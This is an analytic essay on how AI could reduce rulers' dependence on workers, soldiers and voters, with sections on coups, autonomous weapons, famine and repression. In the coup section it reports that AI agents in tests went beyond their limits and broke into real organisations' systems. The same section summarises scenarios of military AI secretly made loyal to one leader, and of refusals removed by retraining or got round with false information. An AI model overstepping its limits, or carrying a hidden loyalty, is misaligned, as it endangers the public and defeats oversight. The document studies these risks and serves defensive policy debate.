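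AI has so far changed whom American firms hire more than how many people they employ. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. This was mostly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing those they had. The researchers cannot yet say how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before AI was in wide use.

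Other figures also suggest a modest effect. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, but American employers lay off more people than that in an ordinary week. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding.

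Rulers also need people to harvest crops, mend water pipes and nurse the sick, and machines cannot yet do most of that work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and could cost less than $1 if mass-produced. But robots would have to improve a great deal before they could match people at every task. For now, workers such as bus drivers still have leverage over a mayor, though junior office workers may have begun to lose theirs.

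Most governments still need to tax workers too. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe taxes on labour as the largest source of government revenue. They give a formula for the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, including AI, so 1 − α is the workers' share. The elasticity ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60% of national income, taxes on labour can raise at most 37.5% of GDP. If the workers' share fell to 10%, the limit would be about 9% of GDP.

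To replace the lost money, Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which they call a token tax after the small pieces of text that models read and write. Governments would collect it in the country where customers use the AI, so companies could not avoid it by moving their profits abroad. Only final consumers would be taxed, so it would raise money only while they had money to spend. Irwin and colleagues want it introduced early, while governments still have a reason to look after people. The tax could keep schools open in a democracy, but it could also provide an autocrat with enough money that he no longer needed his taxpayers.

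### Weapons and police

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Activists say armed forces have deployed drones capable of this in a few cases in conflict zones, but not yet widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports concern about weapons with autonomous features in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. People supervise these weapons to varying degrees.

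Military drones still need crews to transport, arm and repair them, and they cannot search a flat, run a prison or bring a suspect to court. Machines may therefore become good at killing long before they can make arrests. Today, a ruler whose police and soldiers refuse to clear a square can neither detain the protesters nor kill them. With armed drones and a small crew, he could kill them but still not detain them, so partial automation might make repression more lethal.

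Governments have not agreed on a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons. In November 2026, UN-backed talks in Geneva ended with a decision to spend two more years working out an international instrument, which may or may not be binding. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

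Even a treaty might not do much to protect a ruler's own subjects. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which, as amended, covers civil wars but not riots or other internal disturbances. A government could comply with the convention and still kill protesters with armed drones, though human rights law would forbid most such killings.

### Officials and informers

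In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million. Staff had to open letters, listen to telephone calls and type up reports. AI can already transcribe, translate and summarise messages at a tiny fraction of the cost, so far fewer people could now watch a population of that size. AI can also do much of the paperwork in an ordinary ministry, such as sorting applications and drafting replies. Kulveit and colleagues note that people already use it to draft contracts and analyse legal documents.

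AI is less useful where officials rely on experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that use mostly written, standardised knowledge, but rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practice. If government work follows the same pattern, AI will replace a clerk who checks tax returns against a manual sooner than a district officer who knows which landowners understate their harvests.

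A ruler would also need someone to check the machines' work. In the Remote Labor Index tests, one model submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D design was crude. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human ones. For two new models, the AI judge reported success rates two to three times as high as the human judges did. A ruler who used AI both to run his ministries and to report on them might therefore believe the ministries worked far better than they did.

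### Whom a ruler would still need

Even with much better AI, a ruler would need some people for a long time. Data centres need steady electricity, and technicians have to maintain the power stations, cables and computers. The chips wear out, and newer ones soon outperform them. Irwin and colleagues point out that a handful of countries hold most of the advanced chips and other countries have to rent them, which gives foreign governments leverage over most rulers.

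A ruler also needs an inner circle of commanders, security chiefs and senior officials. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could end even this dependence. He could replace these people with AI systems trained to obey only him.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect government AI to be personally loyal to a leader by default, because courts, legislatures and the public would want it to obey the law. But leaders would have reasons to push for personal loyalty, and a crisis could help them get it. In one of their scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The army is afraid of falling behind a rival power, so it deploys them without settling whether his orders or the law come first. In another, the head of a government AI project secretly makes military systems loyal to himself and uses them to overthrow the president.

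A leader could seize power without automating the whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967. Such a small force can succeed if the other troops do not intervene. Once in power, a leader with enough capable AI could replace even the allies who had helped him. Davidson and colleagues warn that so much power in one person's hands could lead to atrocities.

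As long as a ruler still needed a few thousand engineers and commanders, those specialists could demand high pay and good hospitals for their families, but this would do little for anyone else. A large workforce has protected more people because it includes someone from nearly every family and district, so a ruler who let one region starve would anger some of the workers he needed.

### Whether AI would refuse an order

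Davidson and colleagues see people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the scandal helped force Nixon from office the following year. An AI in the attorney general's position might have fired the prosecutor at once, but developers could also train it to refuse such orders.

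Some developers are already trying to make their AI systems refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help with one even if Anthropic itself asks. Such seizures used to require the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and Anthropic hopes that refusal by its models will replace theirs. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind for all developers. They also want AI systems that do AI research to refuse to build secret loyalties into later models.

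Refusals by AI could be harder for a ruler to get around than refusals by people, because copies of the same model would mostly refuse the same orders. When regular soldiers were unwilling, the leaders who organised killings in Bosnia and Rwanda could recruit thugs instead. However, the ruler could change all the copies by retraining one model.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but whoever controls a model can usually undo this with further training. Davidson and colleagues quote a statement by OpenAI that it trains some models for internal research not to refuse, even when the answer would be unsafe. A ruler who obtained one of these models would not need to retrain it.

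A ruler might also be able to deceive an AI system whose rules had not been removed. A soldier knows from the news and his family whether there has been a coup, but an AI system may know only what its operators tell it, and they could tell it that a court had approved the arrests he ordered. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could use AI to search for legal loopholes that a human officer would dismiss but a military system trained to follow the letter of the law might accept.

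They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They put more trust in measures he could not cancel alone, such as oversight by other parts of government and technical limits that the AI company enforces. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

AI does not always obey the people who control it either. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that were being tested on their hacking skills went beyond the tests' limits and broke into the computer systems of real organisations. OpenAI later reportedly shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

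A ruler could not safely rely on an army of such agents. But the agents disobeyed by ignoring limits, not by refusing to do harm, so this kind of disobedience would not protect his subjects. An armed machine that exceeded its orders might kill people he had meant to spare. Developers are also working to correct this behaviour, and if they succeed, the same methods could make AI more dependable for a tyrant.

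### Why a partial transition could be the most dangerous stage

AI seems to be replacing some kinds of office work first, while police and soldiers are still human. In Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing, rulers have the strongest motive to kill people who produce little but could still overthrow them. Office workers could be in that position if AI took their jobs before it could defend the government. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state with powerful AI might come to see people as threats or inconveniences to manage.

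Both sides might also know that the situation would not last. Suppose a country has 100 units to divide each year, and its people have a 30% chance of winning a revolt this year. Next year the ruler's automated army will be ready, and a revolt will have no chance. As in the earlier example, this year has a weight of 0.1 and all later years together have 0.9.

If a revolt destroyed nothing, it would be worth 30 units per period to the people, because it would give them a 30% chance of controlling everything from now on. To prevent a revolt, the ruler could offer them this year's entire surplus, but this year has a weight of only 0.1, so the offer would be worth only 10 units. He could promise them more in later years, but once the army was ready he would have no reason to keep his promise. The people would therefore do better to revolt, and a ruler who expected a revolt might attack them first.

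Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain many wars. It would be less dangerous if few people saw the change coming, because the ruler could then wait. People who live comfortably also seldom risk their lives in a revolt, and some human soldiers would still refuse to fire on them. But the ruler would have a reason to automate his forces quickly and in secret.

The same period might also be people's best chance to protect themselves, because the ruler would still need some of them. If they could set up courts and a parliament that would still control the army after it was automated, they would have reason to believe his promises. Conscripts' gains outlasted the mass army in much the same way, because by then people could use the vote to defend those gains.

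### Whether votes would still give people power

One objection to the whole argument is that voters' power does not come from what they produce. A shareholder who does no work still receives dividends, because courts and police enforce her legal claim to them. A vote is also a legal claim, and AI might make it more secure. Officials who dislike an election result can delay the new government's policies, and generals can refuse to obey it. Machines that reliably followed the constitution would do neither. A democracy could then tax AI and use the revenue to support everyone, as it now supports pensioners.

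Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter much less. Politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Those decisions could become so complex that voters would struggle to understand or criticise them. A state that did not need people's taxes or cooperation would also lose less by taking away their rights.

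The point about complexity is the weaker part of this reply, because although few voters understand monetary policy, they can still remove a government when prices rise too fast. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case about a government that wants to take rights away. A president who ignored an election today would need soldiers, tax officials and engineers to keep working for him, and many of them might refuse. Davidson and colleagues explain that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That loyalty might not constrain a president whose army and administration were automated.

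Voters could therefore keep their power without producing anything, but only if the machines obeyed the law even when the head of government broke it. Voters would need to ensure this before the government automated its forces, while soldiers and officials could still refuse to help a leader who wanted the machines to obey him alone.

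## Famine through neglect, and whether accountability prevents it

Famines test whether accountability can protect people who are of little use to their rulers. A farmer who has lost his harvest or a labourer who has lost his wages produces little for a ruler until the next season, and keeping him alive costs money. The Indian economist Amartya Sen argues that governments answerable to voters spend that money, while other governments often don't.

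### What Sen claims

Sen (1999) wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that "no substantial famine has ever occurred in any independent and democratic country" with a relatively free press. This claim leaves room for small famines and excludes countries under foreign rule. India had famines until the end of British rule. The last, in Bengal in 1943, killed about 3 million people.

In his book *Development as Freedom*, he makes the bolder claim that there has never been a famine in a "functioning democracy" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy*, 2005). A single small famine could refute this. But a defender could reply that a democracy that lets people starve is not functioning, and then no evidence could count against the claim.

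Both versions concern famine, a sudden crisis that kills many people, and not the slower harm of a poor diet. India has had one of the world's largest undernourished populations throughout its time as a democracy.

Sen thinks famines are easy to prevent because the country usually has enough food, but the victims have lost the means to get it. A government can give them paid work, such as road work, so that they can buy food again. He points out that India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, had severe droughts without a famine, although all three were poor.

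Sen gives two reasons why democracies make the effort to prevent famine. Elections and public criticism give a government a reason to act, because it may lose office if people starve. A free press also reports hunger, so the government can't overlook it. Sen often mentions the two together, as in a 1981 lecture, where he credits newspapers with "making the facts known and forcing the challenge to be faced".

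They are separate mechanisms, though, and news of hunger can reach both the ruler and voters. A ruler who didn't know that a district was hungry might send food once he heard. Voters who hear about it can punish a ruler who knew all along but did nothing. A good secret police could replace newspapers in informing the ruler, but not in informing voters.

A famine usually threatens less than 10% of the population, too few to decide most elections, so elections alone don't fully explain how democracy prevents famine. In an essay on OUPblog, Sen answers that democracy also includes public discussion, through which people who have enough to eat come to care about those who don't.

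### Newspapers and votes in Indian states

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) tested both mechanisms using data from 16 large Indian states from 1958 to 1992. Elected state governments were responsible for much of the relief after droughts and floods, and some states had far more newspaper readers than others.

They begin with a model of a politician who helps people in need only if it wins him votes. A share γ of the population is vulnerable to disasters, a share σ of those people turn out to vote, and a share *s* of them have learned that he helped. Among everyone else, a share *v* votes for him for unrelated reasons. He wins if

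γσ*s* + (1 − γ)*v* > 1/2.

If 40 of every 100 people in a state are vulnerable, half of those 40 vote, and half of those voters know what the ruler did, then his help earns him 10 votes per 100 people. Because the three shares are multiplied, he gains nothing by helping if nobody hears about it or if the vulnerable don't vote. The model assumes that he knows about the disaster.

The evidence from the states fits the model. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1% more food through its public system, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed almost 2.3% more. States also responded more strongly where turnout had been higher at the last election and where the main parties were more evenly matched. Public food distribution was about 15% higher in election years and the years before them. A state's average income made no clear difference.

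Only newspapers in regional languages had this effect, not those in English or Hindi. Senior officials could read the English papers, so the press probably worked mainly by informing voters rather than officials. But regional papers also carried more local news, some of which may have been new to officials too.

Newspapers may circulate more widely where citizens are already active, and that activity could itself bring more relief. To allow for this, Besley and Burgess used only the differences in circulation that they could trace to who owned the papers, and they still found the link with relief. Their study measured relief, not deaths, and compared states within one democracy, so it cannot show how many Indians would have died under an autocrat.

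### Whether democracies have fewer famine deaths

Even an elected government can gain politically by doing nothing about a famine. Plümper and Neumayer (2009), in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, argue that relief reduces a government's support among people who have enough to eat, because they pay for it through taxes or higher food prices. If the hungry are few, ignoring them may lose fewer votes than helping them. Autocrats face a similar trade-off, but they can compensate a few powerful supporters for their losses and let everyone else go hungry.

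In a 2007 draft of the study, Plümper and Neumayer used data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. More democratic countries had fewer famine deaths, after allowing for income, population, civil war and other differences. When foreign food aid was available and a large share of the population was at risk, both democracies and autocracies saved more lives, but the effect was about four times as strong in democracies.

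The raw numbers are less clear. The draft covers only 35 famines with recorded deaths, and 23 of them killed fewer than 1,000 people each. Nine of the 35 were in democracies, which made up slightly less than a third of the countries, so democracies had nearly as many fatal famines as their share of countries would predict. The fatal famines in democracies killed about 43,000 people on average, compared with 82,000 in autocracies.

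The average for democracies depends mostly on the 1988 famine in Sudan, which killed about 250,000 people under an elected government. The average for autocracies depends mostly on the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, which killed an estimated 1.5 million. The study counts Bangladesh as an autocracy, but it had held an election the year before, though the ruling party won nearly every seat. If Bangladesh were counted as a democracy, the average for democracies would be much higher than the average for autocracies.

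A count by the World Peace Foundation, a research institute at Tufts University, seems to support Sen more strongly. Of 22 famines in Africa since independence, 13 took place under autocracies without meaningful elections and 8 under autocracies whose elections were not free. The only one in an electoral democracy was in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, during the Boko Haram insurgency. But autocracies governed most of Africa for most of that time, so most famines would have occurred under them even if the type of government made no difference. Seventeen of the famines also happened during conflicts, which can destroy both harvests and democracies.

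Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark*, from the World Peace Foundation, compares famines with each country's score for freedom of expression. Very few famines struck countries that scored above the regional averages. In nearly all the exceptions, either the state was too weak to act or the victims belonged to a targeted minority. Sudan's 1988 famine fits the second description, since most of the dead were southerners and the government was fighting a civil war against southern rebels. Northern voters could remove the government, but they had little reason to do so for people many of them saw as the enemy.

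### Bihar, Malawi and Niger

Critics of Sen mostly rely on three cases in which people starved under elected governments.

Drought struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967. A book by Sen and the economist Jean Drèze lists Bihar among the famines that threatened India but did not happen, largely because the authorities intervened. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) presents it as a counterexample. Official records suggest 1 extra death per 1,000 people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967, or roughly 50,000 and then 175,000 deaths in a population of about 50 million. The records are poor, and some demographers think they are too poor to confirm or rule out a famine. But Drèze, writing alone, later found very little evidence for the common claim that nobody had starved.

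Plümper and Neumayer describe how politics delayed the relief. The national government at first refused to accept that the crisis was severe, partly because it thought Bihar's leaders were incompetent. Those leaders would not declare a famine before the 1967 election. They lost, and the new state government declared one. Bihar eventually received about half of the grain it asked for, most of it from the United States.

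Elections thus delayed the response and then helped bring it about. Besley and Burgess's model would also predict a weak response in Bihar. The state had about 2 newspaper copies for every 100 people over the period they studied, compared with 5 in the average state and 15 in Kerala, and its voter turnout was well below average.

People starved in Malawi in 2002 even though the country had competing parties, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food supplies. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, blames worsening relations with foreign donors when a weak government badly needed them. Malawi had also sold nearly all its grain reserve shortly before the shortage. Voters can punish a government for failing to buy food, but that threat does little good if the government has no money.

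Rubin's *The Niger Famine* also classifies Niger's 2005 food crisis as a famine. The crisis supports Sen's account of how people starve, because the harvest had not collapsed, but people could buy much less food than before with what they had to sell. It fits less well with his account of democracy, because Niger had an elected president, Mamadou Tandja, who told the BBC that August that his people looked well fed.

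Sen could answer that none of these was a substantial famine. De Waal's data partly support him, since every famine in the freer countries except the one in southern Sudan killed fewer than 100,000 people, and nearly all the famines that killed far more were in autocracies. The evidence therefore supports the cautious version of his claim better than the bold one. Elected governments sometimes let people starve, especially poor or remote groups, but they have seldom let a famine continue until hundreds of thousands had died.

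Accountability is not the only protection against famine either. *Crooked Timber* claims that Kenya, which had not been a democracy, was the only African country to avoid famine entirely since independence. That overlooks Botswana, but Kenya still shows that an autocracy can feed its people. China has had no famine since 1961, and has had no competitive elections in that time.

### Incapacity, indifference, recklessness and intent

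Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, divides governments' conduct in famines into four degrees, with the first degree the worst.

| Degree | What the government does | A crime, in Marcus's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: incapacity | Cannot respond, because it is incompetent or hopelessly corrupt | No |
| Third: indifference | Ignores mass hunger, although it arguably has the means to help | No |
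| Second: recklessness | Causes starvation by its policies, learns of it and continues | Yes |
| First: intent | Uses hunger to exterminate people | Yes |

The third degree is the closest to neglect. The first is mass killing through famine, and the fourth is incapacity, where the government could not have saved people at a bearable cost. Malawi in 2002 seems closest to incapacity, and Niger's president at least sounded indifferent.

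Marcus argues that the law of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity already covers the two worst degrees, but that this law is so scattered that officials can blame a famine on bad weather. He wants governments to write a specific famine crime into law. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025), political scientists took up his scheme more than lawyers did. In *Tom Dannenbaum on international criminal law and starvation*, Dannenbaum also argues for a specific crime, but cautions that international trials may not be a useful response to famine.

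A ruler's blame for a famine depends mostly on what he knew and whether he stopped people from saving themselves. Marcus applies this to Ukraine in 1932 and 1933, where the Soviet government raised grain quotas that farmers had already failed to meet. Local officials warned Stalin that people would starve. His government then stopped peasants from travelling to look for food and refused offers of foreign help, while holding grain in state reserves nearby. Marcus thinks this was reckless at best, and that the evidence points to intent.

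### China, 1959–61

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and collectivise its farms. The famine that followed was the deadliest in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, nearly all in the countryside.

Meng and colleagues calculate that, even after the state had taken its share of the harvest, rural areas as a whole kept almost three times as much food as they needed to prevent mass deaths, but the food was not where people needed it. Death rates were also higher in regions that produced more grain per person, a pattern that appeared in no other years.

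Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state collected grain. Planners wanted to take as much as they could while leaving farm workers enough food to work, so they took a larger share from fertile regions. They set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily change it because communication was poor and political tension made it worse.

In a simplified example, two regions have equal populations and the harvest falls by a quarter. The planners mean to leave everyone 100 units of grain.

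| Grain per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 150 | 90 |
| Left to eat | 50 | 70 |

If each person needs 60 units of food to survive, people in the fertile region starve and people in the poor one live, although the two regions together have just enough for everyone. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. They cite a study by Kung and Chen that attributes another 16% or so to local leaders' political radicalism.

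Peasants could do little to make up the shortfall. The state had banned private stores of grain and private markets, and it stopped people from moving elsewhere. They ate in communal kitchens, which could run out of food without warning.

Sen argues that the famine lasted so long because no opposition party or free newspaper could attack the policies while they killed millions of people a year. Officials who reported poor harvests risked punishment, so many reported grain that didn't exist. But ignorance doesn't fully explain the famine. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao, who dismissed him and started a campaign against "rightists". The state collected its full quotas that autumn, and deaths peaked the following spring.

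On Marcus's scale, the famine under Mao may have begun through incompetence, but the leaders became reckless once they had been told about it and continued their policies. There is much less evidence that Mao wanted the peasants dead than that Stalin wanted to break the Ukrainian peasants.

Mao needed China's farmers. About 80% of the population worked in agriculture, and their grain fed the cities and paid for foreign machinery. This need gave the planners a reason to leave farmers enough to eat, but it was also why the state took their grain. In a bad year, the cities' demand for food and the plans for industry came first.

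The state needed the peasants' work, but this also didn't help planners learn which peasants were hungry or give the peasants a way to refuse the state's demands. Starving them hurt the state, because the economists Li and Yang found that harvests fell in areas that had kept less food the year before. The damage to output became apparent only after people had died. From 1961 the government imported grain and allowed some private farming again, perhaps partly because it could no longer ignore the lost output.

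Working-age adults survived at higher rates than the old and the very young, but this happens in most famines, so it need not mean that officials fed workers first. The Communist Party kept power throughout, even though the state relied almost entirely on peasants and tens of millions of them died. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues' argument that a system which relies on people eventually collapses if it fails to meet their basic needs.

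### North Korea in the 1990s

In China the state took food from farmers, but in North Korea it mostly failed to deliver food to people who depended on it. Most city dwellers lived on state rations. Supplies of cheap fuel and fertiliser dwindled after the Soviet Union collapsed, and floods in 1995 ruined much of an already poor harvest. Marcus points out that South Korea had similar floods but no famine.

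The number of deaths is very uncertain because the government allowed little independent research. Goodkind and West, whom Plümper and Neumayer cite, estimate between 600,000 and 1 million from 1995 to 2000. Other estimates reach 3.5 million, out of a population of 22 million. The demographers Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek later used census results and estimated far fewer deaths, between 240,000 and 420,000 from 1993 to 2000.

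The government fed its supporters first. Plümper and Neumayer report that officials and the army received food aid meant for hungry civilians, while whole regions that the regime did not need for its survival got nothing. Andrew Natsios, a former American aid official, argues that the government stopped sending grain to the north-eastern provinces in 1994, before the floods. Many factories there had closed for lack of fuel, so the state had little use for their workers. The region was also far from the capital, where a revolt would have been most dangerous, and the state had long sent people there whom it considered disloyal.

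The government needed its soldiers and officials and kept most of them alive, but it could do that without feeding the rest of the country.

Marcus argues that North Korea used famine to achieve political aims, which would make it a crime. It is hard to know whether its leaders wanted anyone to starve. They ranked people by usefulness and loyalty and were apparently willing to let those at the bottom die, which looks like indifference. But they also knew people were dying and obstructed aid workers who could have saved lives, which is closer to recklessness. Some relief organisations eventually left because they could not reach the hungry.

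Better information would probably have made less difference than in China, because the government knew which regions it had stopped supplying, even if it didn't know exactly how many people were dying.

### Sudan and Gaza since 2024

UN agencies, governments and aid groups now use a common scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), to judge how severe a food crisis is. A committee of independent experts reviews the evidence before the IPC confirms a famine. Confirmation requires signs of an extreme lack of food, widespread acute malnutrition in children and a high death rate.

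In August 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Since 2023 Sudan's army had been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that was besieging the city. The army-led government denied there was a famine, and that December it withdrew from the IPC just before the IPC reported famine in several more areas. In November 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in El Fasher itself and in Kadugli, another besieged city. Each side blames the other for blocking food, and UN human rights experts have accused both of using starvation as a weapon.

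In August 2025, during the war between Israel and Hamas that began in October 2023, the IPC confirmed famine in and around Gaza City and said that more than half a million people in Gaza faced catastrophic hunger. Israel controls what enters Gaza and had let in no supplies from early March to mid-May. Its government called the finding false. It said that the IPC had lowered its threshold for child malnutrition and relied on figures from Hamas, and that Israel had let in plenty of food, some of which Hamas had stolen. The IPC replied that it had used an established measure, based on the size of children's upper arms. UN officials said Israeli restrictions were the main obstacle to aid. More food arrived after a ceasefire in October, and in December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

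The parties therefore dispute both whether famine occurred and who was responsible. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, accusing them of crimes including starving civilians as a method of warfare. They deny it, and no court has tried them. As recently as 2003, Marcus wrote that no one had called for international trials over a famine.

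Neither side in Sudan's war answers to voters. Israel has competitive elections and a critical press, but Gaza's residents cannot vote in those elections. Sen's claim is about what democracies do for their own people, so Gaza does not contradict it. But Gaza does show that a government can be accountable to its own voters and not to the people who are going hungry.

De Waal notes that authorities almost everywhere try to stop or manipulate hunger monitoring. A ruler may know that people are starving and still have a reason to hide it.

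### When a ruler knows but has no reason to act

AI could give a ruler far better information about hunger. Satellite images can already help estimate harvests, and the surveillance system that Amodei describes would pick up complaints about empty shops. In China in 1959, such a system might have exposed the false harvest reports in time to lower the quotas. Meng and colleagues attribute a share of the deaths to inflexible quotas, and that share is a rough estimate of how many lives better information could have saved if the leaders had been willing to act.

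AI could also remove a ruler's reasons to act, if he no longer needed people's work and taxes or no longer feared their votes and revolts. Sen's two mechanisms have usually gone together because newspapers inform both rulers and voters. A government's private AI system would inform only the ruler. In Besley and Burgess's formula, a politician gains votes from *s*, the share of people who know what he has done, and his own knowledge doesn't increase *s*. If the ruler used the same system to censor news of a famine, voters might know less than they do now.

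Better information would make it harder to excuse a ruler. A government that doesn't know about a famine, or can't reach the people starving, belongs in the mildest of Marcus's degrees. A ruler with a daily count of malnourished children in every district, and enough money to feed them, could not claim either excuse, so the same number of deaths would be evidence of indifference or something worse.

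People who had lost their jobs to machines could also go hungry in a country with plenty of food, as Sen describes. His usual remedy, paid work on public projects, would make little sense if machines did the work better, so the government would have to hand out money or food instead. People who lived entirely on state payments would depend on a single supplier, much as Chinese peasants did in 1959, when they had no grain of their own and no right to leave. An error in the payment system or a change of policy could leave recipients with nothing.

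People left unemployed by AI would be much safer if elections still worked. Plümper and Neumayer expect governments to respond more strongly when hunger threatens more people, and mass unemployment could expose most voters to hunger, rather than the usual 10% or less. A party that let them starve would lose badly. Plümper and Neumayer expect autocrats to respond to a larger threat too, partly because they fear riots and rebellion, but autocrats with an army of machines would have less to fear.

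## Repression without a threat: calculation, ideology and personal cruelty

A ruler with an army of machines would have little to fear from a hungry crowd, so he would have one less reason to feed it and one less reason to shoot at it. Much of the research on state violence treats it as a response to danger, which suggests that a ruler nobody could threaten would use less of it. But the victims of some of the worst killings of the twentieth century posed no danger, and in some cases their killers needed them.

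### Violence as a response to danger

*State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport 2007) reviewed about forty years of statistical research on repression. Every study of the question found that governments repress more when people challenge them, regardless of the country, the period or how researchers measured the challenge. Davenport calls this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness" because few findings in political science have held up so well.

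The effect of repression on dissent is much less consistent. After a crackdown, people sometimes protest less, sometimes more, and sometimes just as much as before. Governments keep using repression even though it often fails, perhaps because, as Davenport suggests, a policy is hard to stop once it is well under way.

His law describes what happens when challenges increase. We can't infer from it how much repression would remain if there were none, since a country may be quiet only because its people are afraid. In 2014 a United Nations commission estimated that North Korea held 80,000 to 120,000 people in political prison camps, although open protest there is almost unknown. If revolt became hopeless, the government would no longer need the camps to deter it, but it might keep them anyway.

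Mass killing also seems more likely when a regime is under threat. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004), a study of all 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Guerrillas often rely on local people for supplies, so an army that cannot find the fighters may attack the villages that feed them. Among guerrilla wars, mass killing was much more likely where local people actively supported the guerrillas or where the guerrillas posed a major military threat.

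In the early 1980s, for example, Guatemala's army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages in areas where left-wing guerrillas were active. A truth commission later estimated that the whole civil war had killed more than 200,000 people, and blamed the state for 93% of the abuses it documented. The massacres were partly self-defeating as a strategy, because they led many Maya to join the guerrillas (Leader Maynard, 2022, *Ideology and Mass Killing*). But the army was trying to win a war, and a government that could find every guerrilla from the air would have had less reason to burn the villages.

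Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2013, first published in 2004) extends this argument to genocide. He argues that a small group of powerful leaders usually initiates mass killing as a brutal strategy, often without active support from the rest of society, and that ethnic hatred matters less than people commonly assume. According to a Wilson Quarterly review, also titled *Final Solutions*, he holds that elites choose to kill to gain or keep power when they perceive a threat to it. If he is right, leaders who knew they could not lose power would seldom have a reason for mass killing.

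### Whether secure leaders use less violence

Young (2009), in *State Capacity, Democracy, and the Violation of Personal Integrity Rights*, tested the effect of a leader's security more directly. Young argues that a leader who might fall next month will do whatever keeps him in office now, even if it makes enemies for later. A secure leader has to live with those enemies, so he has more reason to hold back. A state with plenty of money can also calm an angry region by building a hospital there, while a poor one may have only its police.

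Using data on 131 countries from 1976 to 1999, Young estimated each leader's risk of losing office from how long the leader had served, the country's economic growth and how often it had removed earlier leaders. He then compared this risk with three measures of killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, controlling for democracy, income, population, mountainous terrain, war, violent dissent and past repression.

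In all six of his main models, insecure leaders violated rights more, but the effect was statistically significant in only three. Where it was significant, it could be large. On a five-point scale of political terror, moving from the lowest to the highest risk of removal made a country 53 percentage points less likely to be at one of the two mildest levels, 41 points more likely to be at the second-worst level and 6 points more likely to be at the worst. But this compares extremes. The risk could range from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.02, so very few leaders were near the top.

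Young calls his results on leaders' job security "suggestive but not conclusive". He notes that they point to an uncomfortable policy, in which other countries would try to reduce abuses by making repressive leaders more secure in office. He wants more research before anyone tries it.

A 2014 study by the political scientist Emily Hencken Ritter, *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, used data on all states from 1990 to 2004 to examine separately whether governments repress people and how severely they do so. Leaders with more secure jobs were less likely to begin repressing people, but when they did, the violations were more severe. Opponents may seldom challenge a leader who looks secure, and such a leader may have less to lose by severely repressing those who do.

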